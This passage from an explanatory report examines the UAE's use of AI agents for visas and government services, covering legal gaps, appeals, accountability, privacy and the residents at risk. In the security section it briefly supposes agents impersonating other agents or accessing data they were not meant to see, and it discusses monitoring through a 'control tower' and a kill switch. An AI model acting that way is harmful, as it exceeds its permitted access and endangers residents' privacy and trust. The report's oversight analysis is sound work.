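| A hospital or a bank | Not to health, banking or credit data that have their own legislation |
| A company wholly owned by the government | Possibly, since the definition of an establishment includes such companies, but government data remain excluded |

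*Data protection laws*, the summary on the UAE government's official portal, describes the law as an integrated framework for confidentiality and privacy. A resident who read only that summary could easily assume that the law covers a visa application.

#### Exceptions for people who agreed in advance

Even where the law applies, Article 18 gives people no right to object to an automated decision if they agreed to the processing in a contract, if other legislation requires it, or if they gave prior consent.

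The last exception would matter for any private service that works on standing permission, because a customer who switches on automatic decisions could give up the right to object to them. The paragraph on human review does not repeat the exceptions, so, read literally, the customer could still ask for a person to look at the decision. Article 6 also requires that people be able to withdraw consent easily, though withdrawal does not undo what the organisation has already done.

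#### Newer rules on AI

No newer federal law appears to fill the gap. The law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists no dedicated AI law in force, only general legislation on data, cybercrime and pilot projects. One rule it lists covers autonomous systems, but only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone. The guide is undated and may miss very recent changes, but none of the federal announcements about agentic AI since April describes a legal right to a human decision.

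It is also uncertain whether a resident could get compensation from a ministry whose AI agent made a mistake. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide for companies, finds no separate regime for AI liability and points to the general Civil Transactions Law of 2025. But the guide concerns directors and officers, and does not settle the question for ministries.

The UAE has an AI charter with twelve principles. KPMG's *The Future of AI Governance* lists human oversight, transparency, data privacy and accountability among them. These are the right subjects, but principles do not give an applicant a deadline, a reviewer or a remedy.

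### How to challenge a wrong decision

A resident who is wrongly refused has to challenge the decision through the authority that made it, under the rules for that visa or licence. Complaints under the data protection law go to the UAE Data Office and concern breaches of that law, so they are not appeals against immigration decisions. The objection feature in the government's design guide is not an appeal either.

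The announcements about mira and Salama do not set out an appeal route, so anyone refused a visa should ask the authority these questions straight away:

- What was the reason, and which record does it rest on?
- Did an employee make or check the decision?
- How can I appeal, and what is the deadline?
- Can I stay, and will fines build up, while the appeal is pending?

Applicants are safest asking in writing and keeping the replies, along with screenshots of anything the assistant showed before submission. If the authority upholds the refusal, a lawyer can advise on whether a court can hear the case and on the filing deadline. A new application through the same assistant may be refused again for the same reason if the record is still wrong.

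The question about fines is urgent because daily overstay fines could keep building up while the government reviews an automated refusal. The government could prevent this by pausing the fines during the review and cancelling them if the refusal was wrong.

A resident who is charged by mistake should ask for a refund and also ask the authority to cancel the charge, because an agent with standing permission to pay might otherwise pay it again. A resident who finds a wrong record should find out which authority created it, because correcting the copy in one application would leave the original in place for the next one.

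### How officials say humans will stay in charge

Officials promised autonomous decision-making in April but have since put more emphasis on people. Al Gergawi told a workshop for 600 employees that AI agents should enhance people's abilities rather than replace them, Gulf News reported.

Ruba Al Hassan, the Abu Dhabi official who described setting up AutoGov for her car, made a similar case in November. In *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (2026), she argued that institutions must maintain human judgement and accountability to preserve trust.

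The most specific safeguard is a federal "control tower" that Al Olama described in October. According to خليل, it records what AI agents do and how they reach decisions, and both AI systems and employees can audit those records continuously.

Such a system could catch problems that no single applicant would see. If an agent began refusing everyone with a passport from one country, the pattern would appear in the records within hours. The records could also help with an individual appeal by showing which data the agent used.

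But recording a wrong decision does not stop it, and someone has to act on what the recording shows. AI systems that audit other AI systems may also miss the same errors, especially if both rely on the same faulty record. Officials do not appear to have explained who runs the control tower, whether it covers every federal agent, or whether residents can see the records of their own cases.

#### Which decisions a person should check

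Employees cannot closely check every transaction, so human oversight has to concentrate on certain cases. If agents handled 154 million transactions a year, checking each for just one minute would require more than 1,200 full-time staff, and a minute is too short to find a mistake in a complicated file.

According to The Week (2026), the UAE's approach leaves judgement over consequential matters to officials. That leaves open which matters are consequential. A visa renewal is one of millions for the government, but it decides whether the applicant can keep their home and job.

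The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, held a private discussion of the subject at its Middle East branch. It reports that participants thought governments should start with frequent, low-risk services such as licence renewals, parking and permits, and keep human decisions central in immigration, healthcare, welfare, security screening and the courts.

The federal schedule does not follow that order. Residency and healthcare are among mira's first services, while driving and trade licences are not on the list. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because mira could prepare a visa application and leave the decision to an officer. Many renewals are also routine, even though immigration as a whole is not.

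Salama approves simple applications automatically. A reasonable compromise would be to allow such approvals but require a person to make any refusal. Residents would get most of the speed and avoid the worst mistake, a wrongful refusal by software. Wrong approvals would still matter, for instance to security, but they would not harm the applicant. No authority has announced such a rule.

Debo Zhang, who runs the phone maker HONOR in the Gulf, proposed a stricter test in *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts* (Alzaabi, 2026). He thinks agents can fully automate routine tasks, but wants a person involved in any high-stakes transaction that concerns payments, legal rights or sensitive data. A visa renewal concerns all three, but it would need a person only if it counted as high-stakes, and a fee of a few hundred dirhams might not.

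### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Suppose a labour ministry record lists the wrong employer, and mira submits that detail to the ICP, which refuses the visa. The ministry kept the record, another body runs the assistant, a company may have built the software, and the ICP made the decision, so each could plausibly blame another.

Participants in the roundtable said responsibility could lie with software developers, the firms that connect systems, government agencies or individual officials. They recommended deciding before launch who is responsible, putting named officials in charge of highly autonomous systems, keeping full records and having an independent body certify each system. They also wanted legislation in place before governments use agents on a large scale.

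The UAE has partly done this by making each ministry and federal entity responsible for its own part of the project, The Week reports. That should make it clear who has to meet the 50% target. It helps less when a resident's problem involves three entities, because being responsible for part of the project doesn't necessarily make an entity responsible for correcting that resident's case.

Deloitte consultant Mike Horseman told Al Hammadi that governments should give an agent only as much independence as its task needs. He called for clear rules on what an agent can do, when a person must approve an action and how the system records decisions. He also said every action should be explainable and auditable. His colleague Shargil Ahmad said officials would remain accountable for how government operates.

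Deloitte was showing AI products built for Abu Dhabi's government platform at the time, so it has a commercial interest. Its advice is still sound, and residents could use it as a standard. If every action is explainable, an authority should be able to explain a refusal to the person it refused.

Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reports that outside experts warn governance has to move from policy documents to operational controls in the software. Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that governments should sort decisions into those that software can make alone, those that need human review and those that people must lead.

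The government has partly answered this criticism with two operational controls, the control tower and the testing laboratory for government services. It has not published a list that sorts visa, licence and payment decisions in the way Ranjan suggests. Dubai has a separate AI policy for its own government entities, based on principles such as explainability and human-centricity, according to APCO's *From Digital Bureaucracy to Invisible Government* (2026).

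It would be simplest for residents if the authority that issues a decision had to correct any errors in it, whoever caused them. The ICP could then pursue the ministry or the software company, instead of sending the applicant from one office to another.

### Privacy and surveillance

An assistant that works across government needs access to records that offices used to keep separate. This creates a risk that criminals could break in, or that officials could use the information for purposes the resident never had in mind.

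#### Security

Participants in the roundtable worried that an agent might impersonate another or access information it was not meant to see. They called for strong identity checks, constant monitoring and a "kill switch" to stop a system that misbehaves. They also pointed out that keeping data inside the country does not guarantee that services keep running, as recent cloud disruptions had shown.

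Phones are another weak point. Zhang told Alzaabi that a secure government network is only as resilient as the devices people use to reach it. His point is sound even though he sells phones, because someone who can unlock a resident's phone and pass the UAE Pass check might be able to ask one assistant for documents that previously had to be requested through several services.

On security, the government points to its target for secure infrastructure and to FedAI. A shared platform makes it easier to apply the same protections everywhere, but a flaw in it could affect many services at once.

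#### Use by the government itself

Surveillance is a separate concern because it can happen without a security failure. A system that can combine someone's address, employer, family, medical appointments and fines to complete a service could also be used to profile them. Conversations with an assistant would add to that profile, and the control tower's records of agents' actions may contain parts of those conversations.

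The data protection law requires organisations to collect data for a clear purpose and not to use it later for an incompatible one. It also lets people ask whom an organisation will share their data with. But the law excludes government bodies, so residents can't use it to find out whether an immigration officer or the police have read what they told mira. Foreign residents may also hesitate to complain to a government that decides whether they can stay.

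The privacy assurances in the government's data-sharing policy and design guide, as published, do not limit how security authorities may use the information. Roundtable participants asked governments to be open about how they collect and share data and to make people more aware of their rights. One practical way to do that would be to show residents in UAE Pass which authority opened their records, when and why.

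Until the government publishes such limits, residents should tell an assistant only what the service requires. Someone who renews late because of illness can say they have a medical reason and ask where to send the evidence, without describing the illness in the chat.

### Who may be poorly served

Most people who use AI in public services seem to like it. The consultancy APCO reports that, in an international survey, about nine in ten people and businesses that had encountered AI in a government service found it made the process faster and easier. But the survey asked about speed and ease, and the people most likely to have trouble may never have used the service themselves.

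#### Workers whose employers apply for them

Salaried workers are the largest group at risk, because the employer normally files the visa application. The assistant would explain the steps to the company's staff, who would approve the form and receive the result. A construction worker whose passport number is entered incorrectly on the form would have no chance to notice the error, but he could end up without a valid visa.

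The consent rule does little for the worker, who has the most to lose but isn't the one giving consent. A better design would send him a copy of the form in a language he reads, let him report mistakes before submission, and alert him directly if the application stalled. These safeguards matter most when the employer is careless or in dispute with him, because he may otherwise learn about a problem only after fines have started.

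The data protection law can help him a little. It covers private employers outside the free zones, so he can ask the company what data it holds about him and have mistakes corrected. But a worker whose visa depends on his employer may be reluctant to insist. He should at least keep his own copies of his passport, visa and work permit, and check their expiry dates.

#### People who use other languages or little technology

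An assistant may handle a request well in English and badly in Malayalam or Bengali. Rabanser and colleagues treat coping with rewording and translation as a separate part of reliability, so a good result in one language is little evidence of a good result in another. Ranjan considers bias a particular concern in a population as multilingual as the UAE's, and recommends auditing the models continuously, not only before launch.

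The roundtable's report recommends designing services for people with different levels of education and digital skill. A voice assistant could help people who read poorly, provided that it reads back what it is about to submit. People who share a phone, have lost access to UAE Pass or want to talk to an employee will still need service centres and call centres, even if most other residents no longer do.

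#### People with unusual cases

Average accuracy can hide very poor results for a small group. Suppose an agent gets one application in a thousand wrong, but all the mistakes affect the 1% of applicants whose names differ between documents. The error rate for that group would be one in ten.

Such applicants would also be the most likely to face repeated errors, because the mismatch would remain at the next renewal. Authorities could find these applicants by publishing error rates by language, nationality and type of case, and by sending applications with mismatched records to an officer before the software refuses them.
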